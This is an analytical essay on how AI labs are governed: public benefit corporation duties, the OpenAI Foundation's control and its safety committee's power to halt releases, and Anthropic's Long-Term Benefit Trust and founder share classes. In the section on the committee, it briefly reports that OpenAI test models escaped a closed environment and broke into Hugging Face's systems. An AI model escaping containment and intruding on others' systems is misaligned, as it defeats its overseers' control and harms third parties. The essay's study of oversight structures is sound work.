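Gadinis slightly overstates the pressure on an ordinary board, which does not have to sell just because an offer is high. But to refuse, the board must believe that stockholders will do better by waiting, and distrust of the buyer's plans for public debate is irrelevant to that. A PBC's directors could refuse because of that distrust. They would also have more freedom after deciding to sell. In the earlier example of two cash bids for an AI lab, an ordinary board generally had to take $105 billion from the bidder that would scrap the safety team. After the MPower ruling, a PBC's board could accept $100 billion from the bidder that promised to keep the team.

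PBC status frees directors from the legal duty to maximise price in a takeover, but this protects the mission only if they want to use that freedom. Twitter's board sued Musk in 2022 to make him complete the purchase after he tried to withdraw, and PBC status would not have required it to act differently. Stockholders who want the higher price can also try to elect directors who will accept it.

### The six-month delay at a PBC

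Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. A delay that costs $3 billion would be such a test.

If the lab is a PBC, its board can order the delay and say openly that it is protecting the public. An investor who sued over the lost revenue would probably fail, because revenue concerns only one of the three interests the board must balance. The board can also turn down the safety staff. As long as the directors had read the evidence, considered who might be harmed and had no conflict of interest, a court would almost certainly not overturn that decision either.

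The safety staff gain a better argument for the delay, because the directors must consider the risk to outsiders even if it would never cost the company money. A sensible board will also want its minutes to show that it considered that risk, which makes it harder to keep the staff's warning off the agenda. But the staff gain no power to order the delay and no right to sue if the board refuses it.

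Investors who dislike the delay can still vote against the directors at the next annual meeting. The new directors would have the same duty to balance, but if they gave more weight to the $3 billion, the safe harbour would protect them too.

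## OpenAI since 2025: a nonprofit over a public benefit corporation

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that runs the business and sells stock to investors. On most matters, these directors have the usual duty to balance investors' financial interests with the company's public benefit and the interests of people it affects. On safety and security, they may not consider investors' financial interests, and a Foundation committee can itself stop a release. OpenAI accepted these conditions from the attorneys general of Delaware and California after first proposing to end the nonprofit's control.

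### How the nonprofit kept control

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that a new PBC would "run and control" its business. The nonprofit would hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. It would have had no more power over the company than any other minority stockholder. Press reports put its planned stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculated as between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation.

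Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review that October, when news of the plan first came out. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings's office hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

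OpenAI changed the plan in May 2025. It told Bonta's office that month that the nonprofit's board had decided, after talks with both offices and with civic leaders, to keep the nonprofit in control and also make it a large stockholder in the PBC. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen urged both officials to reject the revised plan in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, arguing that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit since at least November 2023. The old LLC agreement had required putting the mission first, and Not For Private Gain warned that a PBC's directors would not have to do so unless the new certificate of incorporation changed their default duties.

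The final terms partly met that objection. OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. In it, Bonta's office agreed not to object to the deal, provided that OpenAI had left out no important facts. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent. On 28 October, Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection on much the same terms, and Delaware accepted the certificate of OpenAI Group PBC.

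### Who holds the stock

When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group and Microsoft roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

These stakes have shrunk because OpenAI has sold new shares. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new stock, Not For Private Gain estimates, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3%. By November, OpenAI was seeking $20 billion more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, as reported in Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. It had raised less than half of the $30 billion it originally wanted. The table applies the same method to everyone, on the assumption that the original holders bought none of the new shares:

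| Holder | October 2025 | After the March 2026 round | If OpenAI raises the further $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22.3% | 21.9% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 23.1% | 22.8% |
| Employees and earlier investors | 47% | 40.3% | 39.6% |
| Buyers in the March 2026 round | – | 14.3% | 14.1% |
| Buyers in the latest round | – | – | 1.6% |

The real figures will differ somewhat, because Microsoft or other holders may have bought more shares and OpenAI also pays its staff in stock. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the Foundation's 21.9% stake would be worth about $274 billion, roughly twice what it was worth at closing.

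The Foundation could also lose shares to the US government. OpenAI has reportedly proposed that several AI companies each give the government 5% of their stock. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not explained whether its 5% would be new shares, which would dilute all shareholders, or existing shares, possibly including the Foundation's.

### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a separate class of shares, Class N common stock, regardless of how much of the company it owns. This stock works like the golden share in the earlier example. Under the memorandum, only the Foundation's board can appoint OpenAI Group's directors while the Foundation holds the stock, and only that board can decide to give the stock up. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business, issue more Class N stock or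 amend the certificate in a way that specifically harms the Class N holder.

The Foundation can also remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain, the certificate lets stockholders remove a director too, by a two-thirds vote. Stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

Suppose the Foundation opposes a removal and has a fraction *f* of the votes. The other holders then need (2/3) ÷ (1 − *f*) of the votes that remain:

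| Foundation's share of the votes | Portion of the other votes needed |
|---|---|
| 26% (October 2025) | 90.1% |
| 22.3% (after the March 2026 round) | 85.8% |
| 21.9% (if OpenAI raises the further $20 billion) | 85.4% |
| 15% | 78.4% |
| 5% | 70.2% |

These figures assume that every share has one vote and that the two-thirds threshold counts all shares, including those whose owners do not vote. OpenAI's statement that all equity holders own "the same type of traditional stock" makes equal votes plausible. But the memorandum also mentions Class B common stock, whose voting rights are less clear. The company needs the Foundation's approval to issue new shares with a vote on directors, except for Class B shares issued in an acquisition. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, took this to mean that Class B shares cannot vote. The opposite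 seems more likely, because shares without a vote would not need an exception. Only the Foundation can appoint directors, so Class B holders presumably vote on removing them. If so, each company that OpenAI buys with Class B shares makes the Foundation's directors slightly easier to remove.

On these estimates, shareholders other than Microsoft and the Foundation have only about 55% of the votes, which is too few to remove a director. Removing one over the Foundation's objection therefore requires Microsoft's votes.

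Even a successful vote would not give investors control. If OpenAI Group's board has nine members, stockholders could remove three in a year, but the Foundation would fill the empty seats and could choose people with the same views as those removed. The threat of removal might still influence directors who want to keep their seats, and Not For Private Gain is right that it weakens the Foundation's control somewhat.

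OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has become harder to dismiss. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) describes an analysis by David Schizer, Elon Musk's expert witness. Before October 2025, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss Altman. The new bylaws require two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors. On a board of nine where Altman is the only employee, six of the other eight would have to agree, so three could block his dismissal. The Foundation could avoid this rule by first replacing the company's directors, but most of the Foundation's board members are also company directors and would be voting to replace themselves.

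### Only the mission counts on safety and security

Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group's certificate must require the company's directors to consider only its mission, which is the same as the Foundation's, when they deal with safety and security issues. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

This rule goes well beyond the default duty of a PBC's directors. They could reject a six-month delay because they gave more weight to the $3 billion. OpenAI Group's directors would need a reason connected to the mission, though they could probably find one, as a charity's directors could. The rule removes the most obvious argument against a delay but does not require the board to order one. Read literally, it also stops the directors from protecting the value of the Foundation's own shares, because the Foundation is a stockholder.

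The rule's reach depends on which decisions count as safety and security issues. It covers everything the Safety and Security Committee does, but OpenAI has not published its own interpretation of the phrase. Suppose the company moves computing power from testing its models to serving customers. The directors can consider profit if this is a budget decision, but not if it is a safety decision. Whoever classifies the decision may therefore determine its outcome. The old LLC agreement avoided this problem by putting the mission first in everything. Not For Private Gain criticizes the new rule because it does not clearly extend to other areas where profit and the mission can conflict, such as lobbying.

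The rule's legal basis is section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a certificate depart from the usual arrangements for running a company. Courts have barely begun to interpret the balancing duty of a PBC's directors, so it is hard to predict how they would treat a clause that replaces part of that duty.

### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

The Foundation's strongest direct power belongs to its Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require the company to take measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even if a model passes the risk thresholds that OpenAI normally uses to decide whether to release it.

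The memorandum also calls for a contract between the Foundation and the company to give the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security. OpenAI has not published that contract or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, so that authority could be broader or narrower than the memorandum suggests.

Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. The chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, but can attend all its board meetings and must receive whatever safety information its directors get.

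In the test case, this committee could order the six-month delay without asking the company's board, and the lost $3 billion would be legally irrelevant. Investors might remove some directors of OpenAI Group, but they could not punish the committee's members, who serve as directors of the Foundation, where stockholders have no vote.

The Foundation's board is a bigger threat to the committee's independence. It could presumably replace the members, or take away some of their authority after notifying California's attorney general. The members' colleagues on the Foundation's board, most of whom also run the company, therefore have the most influence over the committee.

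The committee may not hear of a warning that managers keep from OpenAI Group's board, because Kolter's right to information under the memorandum covers what that board receives. It is also somewhat unclear whether the committee's power to halt releases covers dangers that arise before a release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop them. The public does not know whether the committee heard about the earlier problems.

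The committee could probably have ordered those tests stopped, because its general authority covers the development of models as well as their release. OpenAI has given it oversight of the investigation, and the company later paused some of its training. But a committee of part-time directors needs staff who can notice such problems early, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff.

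### The same directors on both boards

OpenAI keeps most of the same people on both boards, which it says is meant "to avoid fragmented governance" and to advance the mission and commercial success together. But these directors have different duties on each board, except on safety and security.

The memorandum's rules on resources can put directors who sit on both boards in the awkward position of negotiating with themselves. The company must give the Foundation the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. If the Foundation wants 50 of the company's researchers for its philanthropic work, the shared directors should ask for as many as the mission needs, then consider on behalf of the company's stockholders whether 50 is too many.

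The memorandum's main remedy is annual training for directors who sit on both boards, covering their two sets of duties. The trainers are outside lawyers and the compliance chief of OpenAI Group, the company those directors are supposed to oversee.

In September 2026, six of the Foundation's ten directors also had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, by Not For Private Gain's count. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, a major customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026. Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank and Vince runs the financial company BNY, which are also customers. *OpenAI Report Card* also criticises a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, own stock.

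A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but the board itself decides whether a relationship compromises a director's judgment. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board easily passes a test based only on employment.

If most of the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, as Not For Private Gain fears, the Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors would mostly protect current leaders from large stockholders such as Microsoft. The organisation cites a February 2025 press report that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to defend against a takeover by Musk. The report does not prove why OpenAI chose its final structure, but shares that give the nonprofit control can also help block a takeover.

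### What the warrant rewards

The Foundation's warrant could also affect its judgment. In raising the concern about speed mentioned earlier, Not For Private Gain treats the tenfold rise in the share price as a target with a deadline. OpenAI's explanation suggests that the price that matters is the one when the warrant expires, 15 years after the deal. The further the price is above the target then, the more shares the Foundation receives.

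A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 16.6% a year. The share price has probably doubled already. OpenAI's valuation rose 2.5 times, from about $500 billion to $1.25 trillion, but part of that increase was new money. To complete the tenfold rise, the price now has to grow by about 12% a year.

A six-month delay in 2026 would have little effect on the share price in 2040, so the warrant gives the committee only a weak reason to rush any particular model. The incentive to take risks may be more serious. For example, a careful strategy might be certain to raise OpenAI's share price to eight times its starting level, while a reckless one might have an even chance of raising it to 16 times that level or wiping the company out. The average outcome would be the same, but the warrant would pay out only if the reckless strategy succeeded.

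The Foundation's ordinary stock partly offsets this incentive, because it would become worthless if the company failed. The tax filing that Slashdot describes valued the Foundation's ordinary shares at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. If those rights are the warrant, they made up about 16% of the total. The directors receive none of this money personally, and the rule on safety and security should stop them from considering it. But a larger endowment would pay for more charity, so they could easily persuade themselves that seeking one serves the mission.

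### Who governs artificial general intelligence

The nonprofit gave up a promise central to OpenAI's original structure, that it alone would govern AGI. In 2023, Altman told the US Senate that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI at the time, so the nonprofit could in principle have decided not to sell AGI. According to Not For Private Gain, Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI, and the Foundation has no special right to govern AGI beyond its power over directors and its approval of safety and security decisions.

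The Foundation can therefore still block an AGI system on safety grounds. But if the system is safe, OpenAI Group's board, which must consider investors, decides who may use it, at what price, and who keeps the profit. A nonprofit that governed AGI could have given it away or licensed it for public purposes. Not For Private Gain calls the change "a poignant loss", but accepts that nonprofit governance of AGI would be hard to combine with a stock-market listing.

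This loss may matter soon. Altman said in an August 2026 interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

The attorneys general preserved the OpenAI Charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does. OpenAI Group must publish the Charter and use its principles to carry out the mission. But the promise is missing from the company's certificate, so Not For Private Gain does not think it legally binds the company. OpenAI has not explained how it would carry out the promise or decide that a competitor had come close enough.

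### Is the control illusory?

OpenAI argues that the new structure strengthens the nonprofit. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) says the structure gives the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" and keeps the mission at the centre of the business. The Foundation's resources grow with the company, and it can spend them on charity.

Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. That was too strong even in 2025, since the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman two years earlier, although it could not make the decision last. Better evidence against the charge came later, when Kolter told the court that his committee's requests for more information had held up models on occasions other than the two when it formally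 requested a delay.

These examples are inconclusive because the company accepted the formal requests without resistance. A delay that management openly opposed would be a better test, but there is no public record of one.

Even some harsh critics think the Foundation's legal powers are substantial. The blogger thezvi calls the financial terms theft but considers the control terms about as good as anyone could hope for once OpenAI had decided to form a PBC. Thezvi would mainly have added the right to appoint and dismiss the chief executive directly.

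Not For Private Gain similarly describes the outcome as much better than the December 2024 plan and much worse than the old structure. That seems right. Under the December 2024 plan, nobody outside the company could have stopped a model, and now a committee that investors cannot remove can. But the nonprofit used to run the whole business. Now, except on safety and security, it depends on directors who have to consider investors' interests.

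### What the Foundation has done since

The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have a second Foundation director who, like Kolter, does not sit on the company's board. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano had led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021.

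Christiano has the technical knowledge to question the company's safety staff in detail. But Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models, and has had to withdraw from all the center's model evaluations and from all its matters involving OpenAI. The appointment also separated the boards less than OpenAI had originally suggested. OpenAI had written that an existing Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. Instead it added Christiano, and all nine directors who sat on both boards stayed on both.

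The Foundation's staff has grown slowly. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the deal, and still had no chief executive in September. Its recruits include OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who leads its work on helping society withstand the risks of AI, and Jacob Trefethen, who runs its life sciences grants. Not For Private Gain considers these good appointments but notes that they are for giving away money, not overseeing the company. Taylor made the same distinction in court, calling the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

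The Foundation has promised to spend $25 billion on curing diseases and protecting against the risks of AI, but it has not said by when. At the $1 billion a year it pledged in March 2026, this would take 25 years. Some of its spending may replace what the company would otherwise pay for. For example, the Foundation helped launch RAISE US, a nonprofit that prepares American workers for AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute through their businesses.

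OpenAI Group must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Delaware law requires only a private statement to stockholders every two years. OpenAI had published no such report by September 2026, though the first was not due until late October. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain how often the committee has used its powers and what staff it has.

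The attorneys general receive more information than the public does. Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet with the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available four times a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its own Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposed change at the Foundation's expense. The notice requirement doesn't let the attorney general veto the change, but it makes it much harder for the directors to give up the nonprofit's control quietly.

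### The postponed listing

In June 2026, OpenAI filed for a stock-market listing, but it now plans to list in 2027, citing safety. Altman called September "an ill-advised moment to go public", as Garfinkle reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). Later that month, he said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026).

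Safety may not be the only reason. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, had already reported in June that Altman was considering a delay to get a $1 trillion valuation. Private investors have since offered more than that, so price alone is a less convincing explanation. But OpenAI had wanted a $1.4 trillion valuation from them and struggled to raise the money even at $1.25 trillion, so weak demand could also have made a listing unattractive.

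By staying private, OpenAI avoids the pressure of a daily share price, but it still needs a great deal of money. OpenAI lost $39 billion in 2025, Marketplace reports. At that rate, the $20 billion it was seeking in November would cover about six months of losses. Investors who know OpenAI will soon need more can ask for better terms in each round, much as earlier investors pressed for an end to the profit caps.

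A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's right to appoint directors, because the memorandum ties that right to the Class N stock and makes no exception for a public company. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both this right and the committee's contract would survive a listing. A listing might make the Foundation's directors harder to remove, because many small stockholders never vote. If the two-thirds threshold counts all shares, including those not voted, and the Foundation keeps about 22% of them, the other stockholders could not remove a director it supports at 80% turnout, even if they voted unanimously.

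## Anthropic's trust and its special share classes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with no nonprofit parent. Two shares carry most of the control, and neither has any claim on the company's money. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one and uses it to choose a majority of the board, although it needs consent for one of those seats. A company owned by seven co-founders holds the other and can outvote all other stockholders on most other matters. People who bought stock when Anthropic went public in November 2026 got a claim on its profits but very little say in how it is run.

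### A trust with a purpose and no beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, the trustees hold property for particular people, such as a child who will inherit it at 21, and those people can sue if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust, which Delaware law allows, has no such beneficiaries. Its trustees hold property to achieve a purpose. In Anthropic's trust, the property that matters is one share of Class T stock.

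Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its purpose mirrors the company's own. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic balances stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects and its stated public benefit. They therefore have to give some weight to profit even when safety is at stake, whereas OpenAI Group's directors must not consider stockholders' financial interests at all on safety questions.

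Anthropic said in 2023 that it wanted more than the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation, because under that duty alone directors still answer only to stockholders. Someone harmed by an accident with a model may never have dealt with the company and so, unlike its customers and suppliers, may have had no chance to bargain with it over price and terms. Anthropic therefore created a stockholder with no financial reason to put profit ahead of the public.

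### Choosing the trustees

The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative; three other heads of research or charitable organisations; and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Since then, the trustees have picked their own successors, as the directors of many charities do. They need a majority vote and must give advance notice to the nominating committee of Anthropic's board, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), an analysis of the final prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals.

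Shah, who chairs the trust, is the only one of the original five trustees still serving. The other current trustees are Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026 (CNA, *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*). The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

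Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that trustees are not allowed to own Anthropic stock directly, so Anthropic cannot pay them in shares the way it pays some of its directors. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder whom the trust put on the board, has rights to 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the $83 offer price. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* adds that a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of stock in the offering. The trustees therefore have little to gain from a higher share price, but the directors who vote on Anthropic's decisions may gain quite a lot.

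### From one seat to four

When Anthropic created the Class T stock in 2023, its board had five members and the trust could elect one of them. The trust was to gain the right to elect two and then three as time passed or as Anthropic reached fundraising milestones, which would give it a majority within four years. Anthropic phased in this power to keep its governance simple while it was small and to have time to correct mistakes in the design. The board now has seven seats, and the trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026, about a year ahead of the deadline.

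The trust was slower to use its rights. Its appointee Jay Kreps, a software executive, joined the board in 2024 and resigned in May 2026. His seat was still empty that October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the certificate of incorporation then in force. The trust had elected three of the remaining six directors: Hastings; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Stockholders had elected the other three: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, its president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had chosen.

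Under that certificate, the chief executive broke ties on the board. So for more than four months, the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, but Dario Amodei had the deciding vote if the trust's directors voted one way and the rest voted the other. The trustees could have ended this by filling the vacant seat.

The trust also gets advance notice of some major actions. According to loops, these included transferring most of Anthropic's shares and transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. The trust cannot veto either, but it can try to persuade the directors or replace some of them before they act.

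The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources that are reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or when the burden of a request would clearly far outweigh its benefit.

### The five classes of stock

Anthropic reorganised its stock for the listing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes five classes:

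| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
| E | Employees other than the seven co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
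| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors; no general vote | None |

The "general vote" covers everything stockholders decide as a whole, including the election of directors other than the trust's. Only Class A shares were for sale to the public.

The largest known holders of Class N are Amazon, with 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the listing, and Google, with 13.4%. If they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally turn into Class A and gain a vote. Most of the other companies that bought Class N shares alongside the listing, such as Nvidia and Broadcom, supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity.

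These suppliers can put pressure on Anthropic without a vote. Their contracts set the conditions on which Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner rightly cautions that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them. But Microsoft helped bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI in November 2023 without having a vote on the nonprofit's board.

### How the seventh director is chosen

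News reports have described the trust's seats in different ways. The Straits Times reported that the trust would elect four of the seven directors. The Associated Press report in La Nación gave it three, with a seventh director whom the trust nominates but cannot appoint or remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The final prospectus reconciles the two accounts. The trust elects four directors, but one of those seats needs an additional approval:

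| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | Founder LLC and Class A stockholders, in the general vote |
| Three | The trust alone |
| One | The trust, with the nominating committee's consent |

Neither the trust nor the founders can fill a majority of the board alone. Only the trust can nominate someone for the seventh seat, but the committee can reject its nominees. The trust cannot remove the seventh director if the committee objects. The Associated Press expected the founders to control the committee.

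Daniela Amodei can sit on this committee because Anthropic is exempt from a Nasdaq rule. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose a company's board candidates, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half of the voting power to elect directors. Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect a majority of the company's board, according to KSL, and is using the exemption to put her on the committee. The trust's majority therefore allows Anthropic to give a founder a say over the seat that creates that majority.

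Despite the exemption, most of the board is independent, as is every member of the committees that oversee the accounts and executives' pay, according to Financial Express.

### Four founders can carry the general vote

Founder LLC, which holds the Class F share, has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can direct it (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

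The Class F share does not have a fixed number of votes. It always has enough to make up 50.1% of the total. If *A* is the number of Class A votes, the number of Class F votes is:

*F* = *A* × 0.501/0.499 ≈ 1.004*A*

After the listing, Anthropic had roughly 7.5 billion Class A shares, so the single Class F share had slightly more than 7.5 billion votes. If Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, the Class F share gains another billion votes. Anthropic's founders do not need to keep any particular proportion of the company, whereas Zuckerberg has to keep a substantial stake in Meta to retain his majority of the votes.

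The founders also own Class A shares. Each of them had about 3.2% of that class after the listing, or 1.6% of the general vote. Adding these to the Class F share gives:

| Votes | Portion of the general vote |
|---|---|
| Class F share | 50.1% |
| The seven founders' own Class A shares | 11.2% |
| All other Class A shares | 38.7% |

If all seven founders agree, they have 61.3% of the vote. If they split four to three, the four still win with the Class F share alone, even if the other three and every outside stockholder vote against them.

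Their economic stake is much smaller. The seven founders own about 22% of Class A. If Amazon's and Google's stakes are all Class N, Class A makes up at most 72% of the company, so the founders own at most about 16% of the company, and any four of them own at most about 9%.

The founders can use the general vote to elect three directors, defeat any stockholder proposal and block a merger that needs stockholders' approval. They cannot use it to fill the trust's seats or to remove the directors who hold them, such as Hastings.

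Outside investors knew about this arrangement in advance. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company had asked existing stockholders to approve it. Buyers in the listing could also read a warning that they would not be able to change the outcome of a vote, and they still bought about $81 billion of stock.

Founder LLC has most of the votes in the general vote, so it should count as a controlling stockholder under Delaware's 2025 definition and owe a duty of loyalty. Whether the trust also counts is less certain, because it cannot fill a majority of the board seats without the committee.

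### When the founders' control ends

A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share loses its power once Founder LLC has had fewer than three members for 90 days. Until then, a majority of the remaining members can decide how to cast 50.1% of the general vote, which takes three people if five members remain and two if three remain.

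According to The Straits Times, the limit applies to "co-founders or their successors". If founders can pass on their membership, control could last much longer than their careers.

The limit on selling shares seems unlikely to end the founders' control soon. Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the listing, worth some $280 million, or about 1.4% of their holding. The founders have promised to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity, which they can do without losing the Class F vote. After that gift, the seven together would own at most about 3% of the company but would still decide the general vote.

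Once the Class F share is gone, Class A stockholders will control the general vote. They will not be able to replace the board quickly, because Anthropic's directors will then serve staggered three-year terms. The trust will keep its own seats, since its power does not expire. Even someone who bought every Class A share could then elect only three of the seven directors.

The trust should therefore become more powerful when the founders leave. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and the trust to run it once enough of them have left.

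### Who can change or remove the trust

The 2023 design allowed three ways to make major changes to the trust:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and Anthropic's directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders could impose one without the trustees' consent.

The second route should have closed when the trust gained its fourth seat in February 2026. The third route is the controversial one, and the lawyers who designed it call it a "failsafe" that protects stockholders against trustees who misuse their position. The required supermajority was to grow as the trust gained power, because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections later and thought the stakes would be higher.

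The failsafe does not appear in the certificate that loops examined. Under that certificate, converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several other classes. The trust would also have a class vote on any such change. A way to override the trustees would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, the contract that governs the trust. That agreement might, for example, require the trustees to vote for their own removal if enough stockholders demanded it. As of early October 2026, Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement that the trust had apparently joined.

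Before the listing, press reports put the required supermajority at 85%. It is unclear whether that figure still applies. If it does, the support the founders need from other stockholders depends on which votes count. If the whole general vote counts, the founders start with 61.3% and need about 61% of the other Class A votes. If the Class F share does not count, they have about 22% of Class A and need about 81% of the rest. Either way, outside stockholders could not reach 85% without votes from at least some of the founders.

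Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing suggests a different arrangement, in which the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the founders' votes count, and overruling the trust doesn't require the outside investors' support. This may also explain why Anthropic created Class E, a stock for employees that pays nothing and carries votes on only a few matters.

On that reading, the trust can restrain the founders only while enough employees are on its side. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get their way in 2023. Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote instead, which is less destructive for the company but easier to use. They also hold stock and options, so many would lose money if the trust insisted on something that lowered the share price. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to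 put increasing pressure on Anthropic's governance. Employees who can see their share price every day are one likely source of that pressure.

The trust agreement also lets Anthropic, and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, enforce the trust. This probably doesn't give them another way to override the trustees, though some people have suspected it does. Enforcing a trust normally means asking a court to make the trustees follow its terms, and trustees who were doing their job would have a good defence. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to enforce it, so somebody else must have this right, but here only the company and its investors have it, not the public.

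Anthropic has also planned for a Class T shareholder with no commitment to the mission. The directors would still have to follow the rules on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, though those rules leave the outcome largely to the directors.

### Is the trust powerless?

The critics' best evidence is that the trust cannot remove the seventh director without a committee's consent. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trust cannot make everyday decisions for the directors or management. If it disagrees with the directors, it has to go to the trouble of removing them, and it "may not be able to remove a majority". The founders are likely to control the committee, so Gadinis seems right for as long as they are in charge.

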